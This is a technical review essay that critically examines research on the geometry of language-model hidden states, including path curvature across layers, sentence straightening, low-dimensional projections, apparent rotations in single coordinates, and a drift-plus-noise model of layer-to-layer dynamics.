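Di Sipio and colleagues acknowledge that they measure proxies for the curvature of the space, not the curvature itself. They propose defining distances through the scores from which attention computes its weights, but concede that these scores are not strictly a metric. The scores can be negative, and one token's score for another can differ from the score in the opposite direction. To support the analogy, the researchers would have to use such a definition to predict how much each path should bend and compare the predictions with the observed angles, which they do not attempt in their experiments.

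Their last experiment imitates the eclipse observations of 1919, in which astronomers measured how the sun deflects starlight. The experiment tracked the representation of "bank" through the layers in sentences such as "They went to the river bank yesterday", then removed either "river" or "yesterday". Across 50 sets of sentences, removing the word that settles the meaning of "bank" had the larger effect. In BERT-base, it changed the final state by a cosine distance of 0.20, compared with 0.07 for the other word. The turning angles changed by an average of 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees), compared with 0.02 (about 1 degree).

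This is good evidence that context alters a word's path, but attention would have that effect whether the space was curved or flat. The comparison is also confounded, at least in the example above, because removing "river" moves "bank" to an earlier position in the sentence, while removing "yesterday" does not.

### Two measures on the same words

He, Homan and Hinzen (2026), in *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics*, calculated turning and the length-to-chord ratio for every word in a set of English stories. They used Qwen3-4B, which, unlike BERT, generates text from left to right. For each word, they took the states after every layer, leaving out the initial embedding, and averaged 1 − cos φ over the turns.

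Both measures drop at the last word of a sentence and recover afterward. The drop remains in a regression that controls for the word's position in the story, how many grammatical relations are still open, how difficult they are to resolve, and how closely the word's meaning relates to the preceding words. Adding a predictor for whether the word ends a sentence improved the regression's fit much more for these two measures than for the word's surprisal under the model. He et al. suggest that as a sentence nears completion, grammar and context leave fewer possible interpretations, so the model can transform the last word more directly.

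The length-to-chord ratio could fall just because a few steps had become much longer than the rest. But the average of 1 − cos φ doesn't depend on step length, so its fall indicates that successive steps are better aligned at these words.

But some of these paths combine several tokens. He and colleagues average the states of a word's tokens at each layer, and they count attached punctuation as part of the word. The last "word" of a sentence is therefore usually an average of, for example, "home" and the period after it. Such an average can follow a straighter path than either token does, or the period's own path may be unusually straight. Following the two tokens separately would help to distinguish these possibilities from an effect of completing the sentence. So would a comparison with words before a comma, which also have punctuation attached but do not end a sentence.

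### Comparing the results

The last column of the table gives the value for unrelated directions. This value comes from the synthetic paths for the BERT-type models and from the formulas above for the others.

| Study | Measure | Models | Token position | Result | Unrelated directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aubry and colleagues | Line-shape score: length ÷ chord, with every step rescaled to 1 | More than 30 trained models, 12 to 80 layers | Tokens of 1,200 benchmark prompts | 4.25 | about 5.8 |
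| Aubry and colleagues | Line-shape score | Models with random weights | Tokens of the same prompts | 6.54 | about 5.8 |
| Di Sipio and colleagues | Share of turning angles below 80° or above 100° | 12 BERT-type models | One noun or verb from each of 100 sentences | 4% to 39% | below 0.1% |
| Di Sipio and colleagues | Length ÷ chord | 3 BERT-type models with 6 layers | The same words | 3.29 to 3.73 | 2.28 to 2.40 |
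| Di Sipio and colleagues | Length ÷ chord | 5 BERT-type models with 12 layers | The same words | 2.71 to 6.03 | 2.63 to 3.43 |
| Di Sipio and colleagues | Length ÷ chord | 4 BERT-type models with 24 layers | The same words | 5.05 to 10.07 | 4.52 to 4.79 |
| He and colleagues | Average of 1 − cos φ | Qwen3-4B | Average of each word's tokens | Lower at the end of a sentence | 1 |
| He and colleagues | Length ÷ chord | Qwen3-4B | Average of each word's tokens | Lower at the end of a sentence | 5.9 for equal steps |
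| Pandey and colleagues | Mean curvature, as an angle | GPT-2, TinyLlama, Qwen2.5 | Average of all tokens in a prompt | 31° to 35° for analogy prompts | 90° |

The trained models in the collection of Aubry and colleagues have straighter paths than steps in unrelated directions would produce, while the BERT-type models have more roundabout ones. Normalization is a likely reason. In a Llama model, the state is a running sum, so if many layers push it slightly in the same direction, those pushes add up along the path. BERT repeatedly brings the state back to a limited length. The choice of measure may also contribute, because the line-shape score gives all steps equal weight and the length-to-chord ratio does not. Computing both measures for both kinds of model would show how much the model and the measure each matter.

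The large differences among the BERT-type models come partly from depth and partly from uneven steps. Unrelated steps of equal length would give a ratio of 3.5 over 12 layers and 4.9 over 24. For the 12-layer DeBERTa-base, the synthetic paths average only 2.63, so a few long steps must dominate its paths. Its low ratio of 2.71 therefore does not show that its paths are meaningfully straighter than those of BERT-base.

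Pandey and colleagues report the most unusual angles, with mean curvatures of 0.54 to 0.61 radians (31 to 35 degrees) for analogy prompts and other values for other kinds of task. Angles of this size would be unremarkable between successive states, but they are very small between successive steps. In the BERT-type models, most turns in the paths of single words are close to 90 degrees.

Averaging over the tokens of a prompt could produce much of this gap. Suppose 20% of the squared length of every token's step comes from a shared component that keeps its direction from layer to layer, and the rest is unrelated between tokens and between layers. Each token then turns by 78 degrees per layer. The average of ten tokens turns by only 44 degrees, and the average of fifteen by 38 degrees, because the individual parts mostly cancel while the shared component remains. If averaging is the explanation,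 the angles should be much larger for individual tokens in the same prompts.

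## Straightening of sentences in deeper layers

Sequence paths, which go from token to token at a single layer, can also be straight or crooked. If the states on such a path lay at equal distances along a line, repeating the last step would give the next state. In *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*, Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023) propose the straightening hypothesis, which holds that a language model's layers make the jagged path of a sentence straighter. This would make it easier for the model to predict the next state by linear extrapolation and then convert it into a word.

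The idea comes from research on vision. The pixels of a video change in ways that are hard to extrapolate, even when the scene changes smoothly. Hénaff and colleagues proposed in 2019 that the visual system transforms the frames so that they follow a straighter path. They found support for this in human perceptual judgments and later in the early visual areas of macaques (*Primary visual cortex straightens natural video trajectories*, 2021). AlexNet, a network trained to recognize objects, did not straighten videos, so they suspected that straightening requires training on prediction. Such training may not be necessary, since *Representational straightening of natural movies in robust feedforward neural networks* (Toosi and Issa, 2022) reports straightening in networks that have no memory of earlier frames.

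### The angle between successive tokens

Let x(k) be the state of the k-th token after a given layer, and let w(k) = x(k+1) − x(k) be the difference between the states of neighboring tokens. The curvature of the sequence path is the angle ψ(k) between w(k) and w(k+1), which corresponds to the turning angle on a depth path. Hosseini and Fedorenko average this angle over a sentence and track how the average changes from the first layer onward.

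For unrelated states, the angle between successive differences is about 120 degrees. It would be about 90 degrees if the differences were also unrelated, but they share a state, because w(k) ends where w(k+1) begins. Three unrelated states in a high-dimensional space are about equally far apart, so they form a nearly equilateral triangle. A path that goes around one of its 60-degree corners turns by 120 degrees. Hosseini and Fedorenko confirmed this value with 8,408 random paths in 1,600 dimensions.

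### Straight across tokens, bent across layers

The following three tokens have states in a plane:

| Layer | Token A | Token B | Token C | Turn of the sequence path at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (2, 2) | (4, 0) | 90° |
| 1 | (0, 6) | (2, 7) | (4, 6) | 53° |
| 2 | (6, 6) | (8, 6) | (10, 6) | 0° |

The sequence path gets straighter at each layer until it is a straight line. But A and C first move up and then right, so their depth paths turn by 90 degrees, and B's turns by 99 degrees. Most of this movement is shared by all three tokens, and shared movement doesn't change the differences between them.

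The sequence path can also bend while every depth path stays straight. Suppose tokens A, B and C start on a line, at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (4, 0), and at each layer A and C move up by 1 while B moves up by 2. Each token's depth path is straight, but after two layers the sequence path turns by 90 degrees. He and colleagues therefore treat curvature across words and curvature across layers as separate measures.

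### Curvature falls toward the middle layers

Hosseini and Fedorenko measured the average angle for 8,408 English sentences of 6 to 19 words in GPT2-XL. It starts at about 120 degrees, as it would for unrelated states, and falls to about 110 degrees in the middle layers. In later layers it stays low for some sentences and rises again for others, perhaps because the model has to map its states back to individual words. An untrained GPT2-XL shows no systematic change. The researchers found the same contrast between trained and untrained versions of Pythia, OPT (a model from Meta) and RWKV (a recurrent network).

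Larger models straighten sentences more. Across five GPT-2 models with 82 million to 1.56 billion parameters, the fall in curvature grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Hosseini and Fedorenko also trained a 12-layer GPT-2 on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens. The model trained on 1 million tokens hardly straightened sentences. The fall in curvature relative to the first layer increased with training data up to 100 million tokens and then leveled off, although curvature itself continued to decrease.

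To test whether models tend toward straight paths, the researchers gave GPT2-XL the first three tokens of 5,815 sentences and had it generate seven more, choosing the most probable token each time. From about layer 7 onward, the generated sentences were straighter than the real ones. For example, after "He is a", the real text continues "young pup and will learn over", while the model wrote "very good player, he is a". The generated text is also more commonplace and repetitive, and either property might affect the angle. The result also held when the model sampled from its 20 most probable tokens, which makes repetition a less likely explanation. But sampled text still consists of tokens to which the model assigns high probability, so the experiment mainly shows that predictable text has a straighter path.

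Hosseini and Fedorenko also tested the link with predictability by calculating each sentence's surprisal, a measure of how unexpected its words are, from the frequency of three-word sequences in a large corpus. Less surprising sentences had straighter paths, and this correlation was strongest around layer 20. The correlation was weaker when they used only single-word frequencies, so common vocabulary probably doesn't explain all of it.

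### Curvature and uncertainty about the next token

In *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, King, Fedorenko and Hosseini moved from whole sentences to individual predictions. They compared the average of the three most recent angles before a token with the entropy of the model's next prediction. Entropy is higher when the probability is spread more evenly over many tokens.

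In both GPT2-XL and Pythia-2.8B, straighter recent paths correlate with lower entropy, most clearly in the middle layers. The correlation is consistent but weak, peaking at about 0.15, where curvature accounts for roughly 2% of the variation in entropy. In Pythia, it appears about 0.7% of the way through a training run of 300 billion tokens, just as curvature in the early and middle layers drops.

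King and colleagues then shifted one token's state at a middle layer by a fifth of its distance to the next token's state and let the model finish its computation. They did this 300 times per token, with directions drawn from different sets. Shifts in random directions and shifts along the main directions in which states vary across the data changed the angle but had no reliable effect on entropy. Only shifts along the directions of the sentence's own path had a consistent effect, raising entropy more when they bent the path more. This relationship was strongest for shifts within the plane of the two most recent differences.

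King and colleagues see this as support for extrapolation, which should depend only on bends along the path. But they weighted the comparison so that the angle changed by a similar amount for every set of directions. If the angle itself controlled uncertainty, a given change in angle should matter whichever way the state moved. Another possible explanation is that later layers use information from the directions in which recent tokens differ, and a shift along these directions affects both the angle and the prediction. The relationship reversed in Pythia's late layers, but the researchers gave that result little weight because the shifts there also disrupted the model's ranking of possible next tokens.

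Their last experiment changed curvature during training. They trained small 12-layer models on 100 million tokens, some with a penalty on the angles at layers 7 and 8 and others with a reward for larger angles. The straightened models had slightly lower entropy, meaning more confident predictions, on all three test datasets, and the bent ones had higher entropy on two. This comparison included only sentences whose curvature changed as intended in both kinds of model. All the models had similar loss on held-out text, so straightening did not noticeably improve their prediction of the actual next token.

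### Does extrapolation explain the straightening?

At an angle of 110 degrees, the path is still far from straight, because each difference points partly back against the one before. If successive differences have equal length s and the angle between them is ψ, extrapolating by repeating the last difference gives an error of s√(2 − 2 cos ψ). This is 1.64s at 110 degrees, while guessing that the next state will equal the current one gives an error of s. Extrapolation is more accurate than this guess only at angles below 60 degrees, so it wouldn't work on the full states of GPT2-XL.

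The hypothesis might still hold for part of each state. King and colleagues cite Lubana and colleagues (2025), who split each state into a component that is predictable from earlier tokens and a remainder that is new. The predictable component follows a smooth path, and editing it changes the model's predictions. This is probably the best argument for the hypothesis, although a component computed from largely the same earlier tokens each time would tend to change smoothly anyway.

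Overlapping context can also lower the angle without any extrapolation. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *The human language processing system straightens natural speech*, analyze a simple random process in which each state is ρ times the previous state plus a new random vector. The angle then satisfies

cos ψ = (ρ − 1) / 2

The angle between successive steps is 120 degrees if nothing carries over from one state to the next (ρ = 0), and it approaches 90 degrees as ρ approaches 1. A carry-over of 0.32 is enough to produce 110 degrees. The direction of the last step does not help predict such a process, because earlier states add no information once the current state is known.

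Attention could easily produce this much overlap. Suppose the tokens start with unrelated vectors of equal length, and an attention head adds a quarter of the preceding token's vector to each one. The angle falls from 120 to 110 degrees. Adding the same vector to every token would not change the angle, because that vector cancels out of the differences. Hosseini and Fedorenko's ablations fit this explanation. Disabling part of the attention computation in a single early layer weakened the straightening, but their conference poster reports that disabling an MLP did not. They acknowledge that slowly changing context could explain their results and propose training models on artificial data in which the length of the useful context varies.

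Shuffled text, in which neighboring words are unrelated, provides a partial test. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) found that straightening in Gemma 2 27B was much weaker when they shuffled the tokens of each passage. An attention head that copied from the preceding position regardless of content would straighten shuffled text as much as intact text. The overlap must therefore depend at least partly on how the tokens relate to one another, which a model has to learn.

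Hosseini and colleagues also assigned words to the squares of a 6 × 6 grid and gave the model random walks over the grid as lists of words. With more context, the model gave higher scores to words on neighboring squares, and new five-word walks followed straighter paths in the middle layers. Across five context lengths, the average straightening correlated with the scores for neighboring words at 0.99.

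Extrapolation can't predict a random walk, so this is weaker evidence that straightening supports prediction than it looks. From a square in the interior, the walk is equally likely to continue straight, turn left, turn right or go back. If the model placed every word at its position on the grid, the average turn would be 90 degrees, well below 120, even though the last step wouldn't help predict the next one. The model may have learned which words are neighbors and given them similar states, which would both improve its predictions and lower the angle.

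In other tasks, correct prediction did not always come with straightening. Hosseini and colleagues gave the model lists of questions and answers, such as countries and their capitals, and examined cases in which it answered correctly. With more examples, the path through the fixed text between question and answer became straighter, but the path through the answer did not. In a riddle task, the path through the answer was less straight after eight examples than after none.

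Training is clearly necessary for the effect in language models, and predictable text tends to have straighter paths. The evidence that straightness itself improves prediction is much weaker. King and colleagues cite one supporting result from Huang and colleagues (2026), who found that models learned from less data with an added training objective that keeps token paths locally straight. But King and colleagues' own penalty left the loss about the same, and a modest overlap between neighboring states is enough to produce the fall to 110 degrees. Most of the effect therefore seems more likely to be a by-product of learning how words relate to their context.

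Overlap from one state to the next may not explain all of the straightening. In WavLM, a speech model, the angle falls by about 40 degrees across the layers after training. When Xu and colleagues estimated ρ from the model's activations and used it to calculate the angles, the calculated angles also fell, but by less. The same comparison in a text model would show how much of the straightening is not explained by overlap.

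### Straightening in a two-dimensional autoencoder space

Fernando and Guitchounts also report straightening, but of depth paths. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to reduce each 4,096-number state of Llama 3.1 8B to two numbers. In this two-dimensional space, the average depth path of 1,000 text samples curves at first and then straightens, with growing distances between successive layers.

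This wouldn't replicate Hosseini and Fedorenko's finding even if both studies had used the same model, because sequence paths can straighten while every depth path bends, as the three-token example shows. Fernando and Guitchounts also describe the shape of a plotted average without reporting an angle or comparing it with a random baseline.

The shape of the path is hard to interpret because the autoencoder is nonlinear and is trained to reconstruct its inputs accurately, not to preserve distances or angles. It could therefore straighten a curved path without losing information. For example, the points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9) lie on a parabola, but the reversible map that sends (x, y) to (x, y − x²) places them on a straight line, and an autoencoder could learn something similar. The early part of the path is the least reliable, because the autoencoder reconstructs the states of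 the early layers worst. The straightening in the plot may reflect the model's computation, but it could equally come from the compression.

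## Shared paths, few dimensions and apparent rotations

Sarfati and colleagues plotted the paths of 1,000 chunks of *Walden* through the layers of GPT-2 medium, using the three leading singular vectors of the states after the last layer as axes. The paths form a tight bundle, even though the chunks cover different subjects and end in different words. A few axes can show most of what the texts have in common while leaving out most of what sets them apart, so we can't conclude from the plot that the model does nearly the same thing to every text, or that it needs only a few dimensions to do it.

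### The shared path and the variation around it

Write hᵢ(l) for the state of input i after layer l, and μ(l) for the average state of all inputs. The averages form the shared path, and each input's own path is

hᵢ(l) = μ(l) + δᵢ(l)

where δᵢ(l) is the input's individual deviation. The paths look like a bundle whenever μ moves much further than the inputs deviate from it, whatever the deviations contain.

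Some of what the paths share has little to do with the text. Every path in this experiment belongs to the 50th token of its chunk, so GPT-2 adds the same position vector to all of them at the start. Its sublayers also add the same learned offsets for every input.

The shared path can't determine which word follows a particular text, because it is the same for all texts. If two prompts lead to different predictions, their final states differ by δᵢ(24) − δⱼ(24), because μ cancels out. Sarfati and colleagues therefore suggest that the "meaning" of a state lies in its individual variation. The shared path still affects the output. It can raise the score of common words such as "the" for every input, and it contributes to the length by which the final normalization divides.

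A plot with three axes can make the variation look much smaller than it is. Suppose the shared path covers a distance of 100, and the inputs vary around it with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 1,024 directions. On the plot, the bundle is a hundred times longer than its spread along any axis. In the full space, a typical state is √1,024 = 32 away from the shared path, and two states are typically 45 apart. (Sarfati and colleagues chose axes along which the states extend far, so their plot probably understates the spread less than this.)

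The bundle also appears without meaningful text or trained weights. When Sarfati and colleagues fed GPT-2 random sequences of tokens, the paths clustered around a route similar to that of real text. When they reset all the model's weights to random values, the paths of the *Walden* chunks still moved away from their starting points side by side. When they reset only layers 13 to 24, the paths stopped at their position after layer 12 and spread out around it. So training shapes how the bundle moves, but the existence of a bundle is little evidence of what the model has learned.

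Real and random text did differ in the full space, where a flat boundary could separate their states at every layer. This separation is informative because Sarfati and colleagues typically used at least 3,000 chunks. In 1,024 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate almost any two groups totaling up to 1,025 points, so the same result with a few hundred texts would mean little.

### Keeping 256 of 1,024 dimensions

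To find out how many dimensions matter for prediction, Sarfati and colleagues kept only the part of each state that lies along the first K singular vectors of its layer. They made this cut after every layer and compared the resulting next-token probabilities p_K with the original probabilities p, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p_K ‖ p) = Σ p_K(w) ln( p_K(w) / p(w) )

The sum runs over all words w in the vocabulary, and the divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical. The baseline was the average divergence between the predictions for unrelated inputs. With about 256 of the 1,024 dimensions, the divergence was only about 10% of this baseline.

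A remainder of 10% can still matter. If the baseline were 5, for example, the remaining divergence would be 0.5, about what results from changing the probabilities of two equally likely words to 95% and 5%.

Even so, 256 dimensions are far more than the three in the plot. Because the states were not centered, the first of those three mostly reflects their average, which leaves only about two to show how inputs differ.

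The order of the singular vectors also reflects how far the states extend in each direction, not how much each direction affects the prediction. Suppose a state has two coordinates, x with a standard deviation of 10 and y with a standard deviation of 1, and the model computes the scores

dog: x + 2y

cat: x − 2y

The coordinate x accounts for 99% of the variance, but it adds the same amount to the scores for "dog" and "cat", so it has no effect on their probabilities. A plot of x would therefore not show which word is more likely.

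The 256 directions form a flat subspace that tilts slightly from one layer to the next. Sarfati and colleagues later use this gradual change to build an equation of motion for the paths. They describe these subspaces together as a curved manifold of about 256 dimensions that extends through the full space, because expressing the leading directions across the layers requires all 1,024 original coordinates. That argument is weak, since even a single fixed direction usually has a nonzero value in every coordinate. A better test would be to count how many dimensions the 24 sets of 256 directions span together.

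256 directions may not be the minimum. The errors from 24 successive cuts can accumulate, so fewer directions might be enough with a cut at a single layer. Fewer might also be enough if one chose them by their effect on the output instead of by their singular values.

### Three counts of dimensions

"Low-dimensional" can refer to the number of principal components that capture most of the variance, the number of directions needed to reproduce the output, or the intrinsic dimension, which is the number of values needed to specify a point within the set of states. These counts can be very different. Take points of the form

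(cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, ..., cos 10θ, sin 10θ)

with θ spread evenly around the circle. The intrinsic dimension is 1, because θ alone determines the point. The variance is spread equally over 20 principal components, so any two of them capture just 10% of it. If the prediction depends only on whether sin θ is positive, one direction is enough to reproduce it.

Sarfati and colleagues counted the directions needed for the output. They refer to a manifold but did not measure its intrinsic dimension, which could be much lower than 256.

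### Dimensionality over depth

In Llama 3.1 8B, Fernando and Guitchounts found that later layers need fewer principal components than early ones to explain the same share of the variance. But they computed the components from all layers pooled together, so the late layers, whose states are longer, dominate the components. Suppose early states vary equally along 100 directions, and late states vary ten times as much along 100 other directions. The first 100 pooled components would then capture all the variation in the late states and none in the early ones, although both vary along 100 dimensions. Computing separate components for each layer would avoid this problem.

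*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) describes a different pattern in eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It measures the effective rank of the states, a count of dimensions that gives little weight to directions with little variation. The effective rank increases over roughly the first fifth of the layers and then stays about level through a long middle phase, except in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, where it dips by about 80 dimensions in the middle. In the last fifth, the layers' updates become up to ten times longer, but in seven of the eight models they concentrate in fewer directions.

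They derived the phases from a lens, a map trained to predict the model's final output from the state h at an intermediate layer. The lens replaces h with

(I + A) h + b

and applies the model's own final normalization and unembedding. Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged, while A and b are the learned correction. Lombardo and colleagues found the directions to which A responds most strongly and compared them between neighboring layers. The similarity rises, levels off and falls again, and they placed the boundaries where it bends. On average, the three phases cover 20%, 59% and 21% of the layers.

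They interpret the phases as collecting candidates for the next token, choosing among them, and encoding the chosen token in a form that the unembedding can decode. The accuracy of the lens supports a gradual version of this interpretation. After the first layer, its top prediction matches the model's final prediction in roughly a fifth to a third of cases, and the rate rises steadily across all three phases. The sharp boundaries are less certain, because the method always places one in each half of the network and would divide any profile with a single hump into three phases.

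Lombardo and colleagues also cite their earlier finding that a correction A with a rank of 3% to 10% of the model's dimensions works as well as an unrestricted one. The identity matrix still passes the whole state through, so the prediction may need more dimensions than the correction's rank suggests. At the last layer, for example, a correction of zero reproduces the output exactly, even if the prediction depends on hundreds of dimensions. Sarfati and colleagues got their figure of 25% by removing dimensions from the state itself, so it is better evidence of how many the output requires.

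### Smooth curves from unrelated steps

Principal components can make a random path look orderly. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) derives what happens to a path of n steps in unrelated directions. Its position along the k-th component at step t is proportional to

cos(πkt/n)

Plotting the first two components against each other therefore gives a parabola, because cos 2x = 2 cos² x − 1. Other pairs produce other Lissajous curves, the figures traced by combining two oscillations. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these curves closely.

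In the full space, such a path turns by about 90 degrees at every step, but the plot shows one smooth bend. The variance along the k-th component falls as 1/k², so the first two components of a long walk hold about 76% of the total. So the walk looks nearly two-dimensional, even though its steps go in a thousand unrelated directions.

Fernando and Guitchounts describe the dynamics of Llama 3.1 8B as remarkably low-dimensional, partly because the paths follow a consistent curve in a plot of two principal components. An average path with unrelated steps could produce a similar curve, so they would need to compare their curve with that of a random walk with the same step lengths. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, note more generally that methods like principal component analysis optimize particular statistical features of the data and can produce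 a misleadingly simple picture.

Projection can also change the direction and sharpness of a turn. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* (Kuzmina, Kriukov and Lebedev, 2024) compared the curvature of brain-activity paths before and after projection. Some projected paths turned in a different direction from the originals, and others had sharp local bends that the originals lacked. A similar effect may explain why Sarfati and colleagues saw straight paths through an untrained GPT-2, while Aubry and colleagues, who worked in the full space, found more roundabout paths in untrained models than in trained ones.

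### Do single coordinates follow orbits?

Fernando and Guitchounts also claim to have found rotation in individual coordinates of the state. For each of the 4,096 coordinates in Llama 3.1 8B, they plotted the value against its rate of change from one recording to the next. They counted rotations by adding up the curve's changes of direction and dividing the sum by a full turn. The curves made an average of 10.74 rotations over 64 recordings, compared with about zero across 1,000 shuffles of the layer order for each coordinate. They compare the curves to unstable periodic orbits, which are repeating paths that nearby paths move away from.

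Any fluctuating quantity, such as the temperature in a garden or the price of a share, tends to trace loops when plotted against its own rate of change. If the rate of change is on the vertical axis, the point moves right in the upper half of the plot, where the value is rising, and left in the lower half, where it is falling. Each time the value goes up and comes back down, the point completes a clockwise loop.

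One can calculate how many rotations to expect from pure chance. Suppose a coordinate follows a random walk with independent, normally distributed steps d(l), and the gradient at each recording is the average of the steps before and after it. From one recording to the next, the point in the plot moves by

( d(l), [d(l+1) − d(l−1)] / 2 )

The direction of this movement turns clockwise by an average of 90°/√2, or about 64 degrees, per recording. The 64 recordings contain 62 such turns, which add up to 11 rotations. A coordinate that wandered at random would therefore rotate about as often as the coordinates that Fernando and Guitchounts measured. (Their formula gives clockwise turns a negative sign, so 10.74 is presumably an absolute value.)

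They also report abrupt changes of direction, and loops that circle several different centers and often spiral outward. A random walk would account for these too. It has no fixed center, and its loops grow if its steps get longer with depth.

The shuffled control doesn't rule out this explanation. Shuffling the values and then recalculating the gradients would still produce curves that circle clockwise, about 15 times for independent, normally distributed values. An average near zero therefore suggests that Fernando and Guitchounts calculated the gradients first and shuffled them afterward. In that case, a positive gradient no longer means that the next value will be higher, and nothing makes the point circle in one direction. The control would then show only that each gradient was calculated from the values around it, which is true of any sequence.

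### The dispute over rotations in the motor cortex

Neuroscientists have argued about a similar claim since 2012, when Churchland and colleagues reported that activity in the motor cortex of monkeys rotates during reaching movements, in the same direction whichever way the monkey reaches. They reduced the activity to six principal components, written as a vector X, and fitted the equation

dX/dt = MX

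where M can only be a matrix that produces rotations. Their method, jPCA, then plots the plane in which the rotation is strongest. They took the result as evidence that the motor cortex generates movement as a dynamical system, whose current state drives its next one.

*Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation* (Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues, 2019) reanalyzed the data and found that the 218 neurons reached their peak activity in roughly the same order across all 108 variants of the task. A consistent order is enough to produce rotation. For example, if one neuron's activity follows a sine and another's a cosine, plotting one against the other gives a circle. When the researchers shuffled the task variants separately for each neuron, which left the order of the peaks largely intact, the principal components still traced curves.

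They then simulated neurons with bell-shaped responses of random size, each peaking slightly later than the one before. The simulation contained nothing specific to movement, but jPCA produced circles. When all the neurons peaked at the same time, the circles disappeared. (By default, jPCA subtracts the average response over all task variants, so the researchers had to vary the starting time between groups of variants before it found the rotation.) Lebedev and colleagues concluded that such plots show the delays between neurons but reveal little about the mechanism behind them.

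Others have defended the original interpretation. According to *Rotational dynamics versus sequence-like responses*, Vyas and colleagues objected that the timing and shape of real neural responses vary too much between movements for a simple sequence to explain the rotations. The paper replies that many neurons do respond consistently. Kuzmina and colleagues recount how researchers developed increasingly strict shuffles. The original shuffles could not distinguish a dynamical system from a model in which neurons merely represent features of the movement, but researchers using a later, more complex method found that the dynamical structure was not a by-product of simpler features. Kuzmina and colleagues nevertheless conclude from their own analysis that rotations and waves of activity are typically the same phenomenon.

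The claim about Llama is easier to explain away, because a single fluctuating coordinate can produce the loops without any consistent order among coordinates. A suitable null model would keep the sizes of each coordinate's steps in their original sequence, give every step a random sign, rebuild the values and recalculate the gradients. This would preserve the growth of the steps and show whether the real coordinates rotate more often than they would by chance.

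Even extra rotations would not establish a periodic orbit, which requires the whole state to return to where it was. Fernando and Guitchounts also found that most coordinates grow in magnitude and tend to keep their sign from layer to layer, so the state as a whole moves away from its starting point while its individual coordinates fluctuate.

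## A linear drift with random noise

Sarfati and colleagues also described the *Walden* paths with an equation of motion. A linear map carries each last-token state from layer to layer, and random noise accounts for the distance between the predicted state and the true one. The noise has only two parameters, and its form also fits several larger language models, apart from anomalies at the first and last layers. The predicted clouds of states look almost the same as the real ones, but much of this agreement follows from how the linear map is built. The noise also doesn't accumulate over the layers as the equation assumes.

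### How a deterministic network can have noise

Suppose two prompts have the same last-token state, but the next layer moves it by (1, 1) for one prompt and by (1, −1) for the other because their earlier words differ. The best prediction for someone who sees only that state is a move of (1, 0) for both, which leaves errors of (0, 1) and (0, −1). These errors look random to that observer, even though the earlier words determine them.

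The drift at a state x is the average step of all inputs that pass through x, and the noise is the difference between each input's step and that average. By definition, the noise averages zero at every x. In practice, no two of a few thousand texts have exactly the same state, so researchers have to assume a simple form for the drift, usually a linear one. The noise then also includes any part of the drift that this form doesn't capture, such as the nonlinear response of an MLP.

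A stochastic equation treats its errors as random noise that averages zero and is independent of the current state and of earlier noise. Independence is doubtful for a transformer, because the earlier words that caused the error at one layer are still in the context at the next. If those words push a state upward by 1 at each of ten layers, it ends up 10 above the prediction. Independent pushes of the same size, up or down at random, would typically leave it only about 3 away.

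### Rotating and stretching the cloud

Since the layer number plays the part of time here, write t for it, and s for the number of layers ahead. For N chunks of *Walden*, usually between 3,000 and 14,000, Sarfati and colleagues put GPT-2 medium's last-token states after layer t side by side as the columns of a table M(t), which has 1,024 rows and N columns. Singular value decomposition then gives

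M(t) = U(t) S(t) V(t)ᵀ

where ᵀ means that rows and columns trade places. The columns of U(t) are the singular vectors, and the diagonal matrix S(t) holds the singular values σᵢ(t). Together they describe how the cloud of states is oriented and how far it extends in each direction. V(t) has one row per chunk and records where each chunk sits within the cloud.

The prediction for s layers later uses only the orientation and extent of the two clouds:

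ĥ(t+s) = U(t+s) S(t+s) S(t)⁻¹ U(t)ᵀ h(t)

Read from right to left, the formula takes the state's coordinates along the singular vectors of layer t, multiplies the i-th coordinate by σᵢ(t+s)/σᵢ(t), and uses the results as coordinates along the singular vectors of layer t+s. For example, suppose a state has a coordinate of 6 along the second singular vector of layer 12, and the second singular value rises from 100 to 150 by layer 14. The predicted state then has a coordinate of 9 along the second singular vector of layer 14. Sarfati and colleagues compare this to the deformation of an elastic solid, in which every point keeps the same neighbors.

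Clouds of points extrapolated from layers 12, 14, 16 and 18 to layer 21 closely overlap the true cloud when plotted along the second and third singular vectors. A trained linear classifier could not separate the predicted points from the true ones, even for predictions many layers ahead.

### What the prediction leaves over

For every pair of layers, the researchers subtracted the predicted states from the true ones and examined these residuals along each of the 1,024 coordinates. The residuals average close to zero. Except in the early layers, they follow a bell curve. They also appear isotropic, meaning that they vary by the same amount in every direction, and the researchers found no correlations between coordinates. The variance of each coordinate is roughly

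a · exp(k(t+s))

with k about 0.18 for GPT-2 medium. The variance thus grows by about 20% per layer, and the typical size of a residual by about 9%. The formula contains only the sum t+s, which is the number of the layer being predicted.

The reported values of a are about 0.64 for GPT-2 medium and −5.4 for Llama 2 7B. A variance can't be negative, so a can't be −5.4. Sarfati and colleagues got their values by fitting a straight line, whose intercept is ln a, to the logarithm of the variance. If both numbers are intercepts, a is e^0.64 ≈ 1.9 for GPT-2 medium and e^−5.4 ≈ 0.0045 for Llama 2.

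The color scales of the plots support this reading. For Llama 2, the labels run from −2 to 1. With a = 0.0045 and the reported k of 0.27, the base-10 logarithm of the variance rises from −2.1 at layer 2 to 1.4 at layer 32. For GPT-2 medium, the labels run from 0.5 to 2.5. Setting a to 1.9 gives a range of 0.4 to 2.2, while 0.64 gives 0.0 to 1.7. A simulation that used 0.64 for a would make the variance of the noise a third of its correct value.

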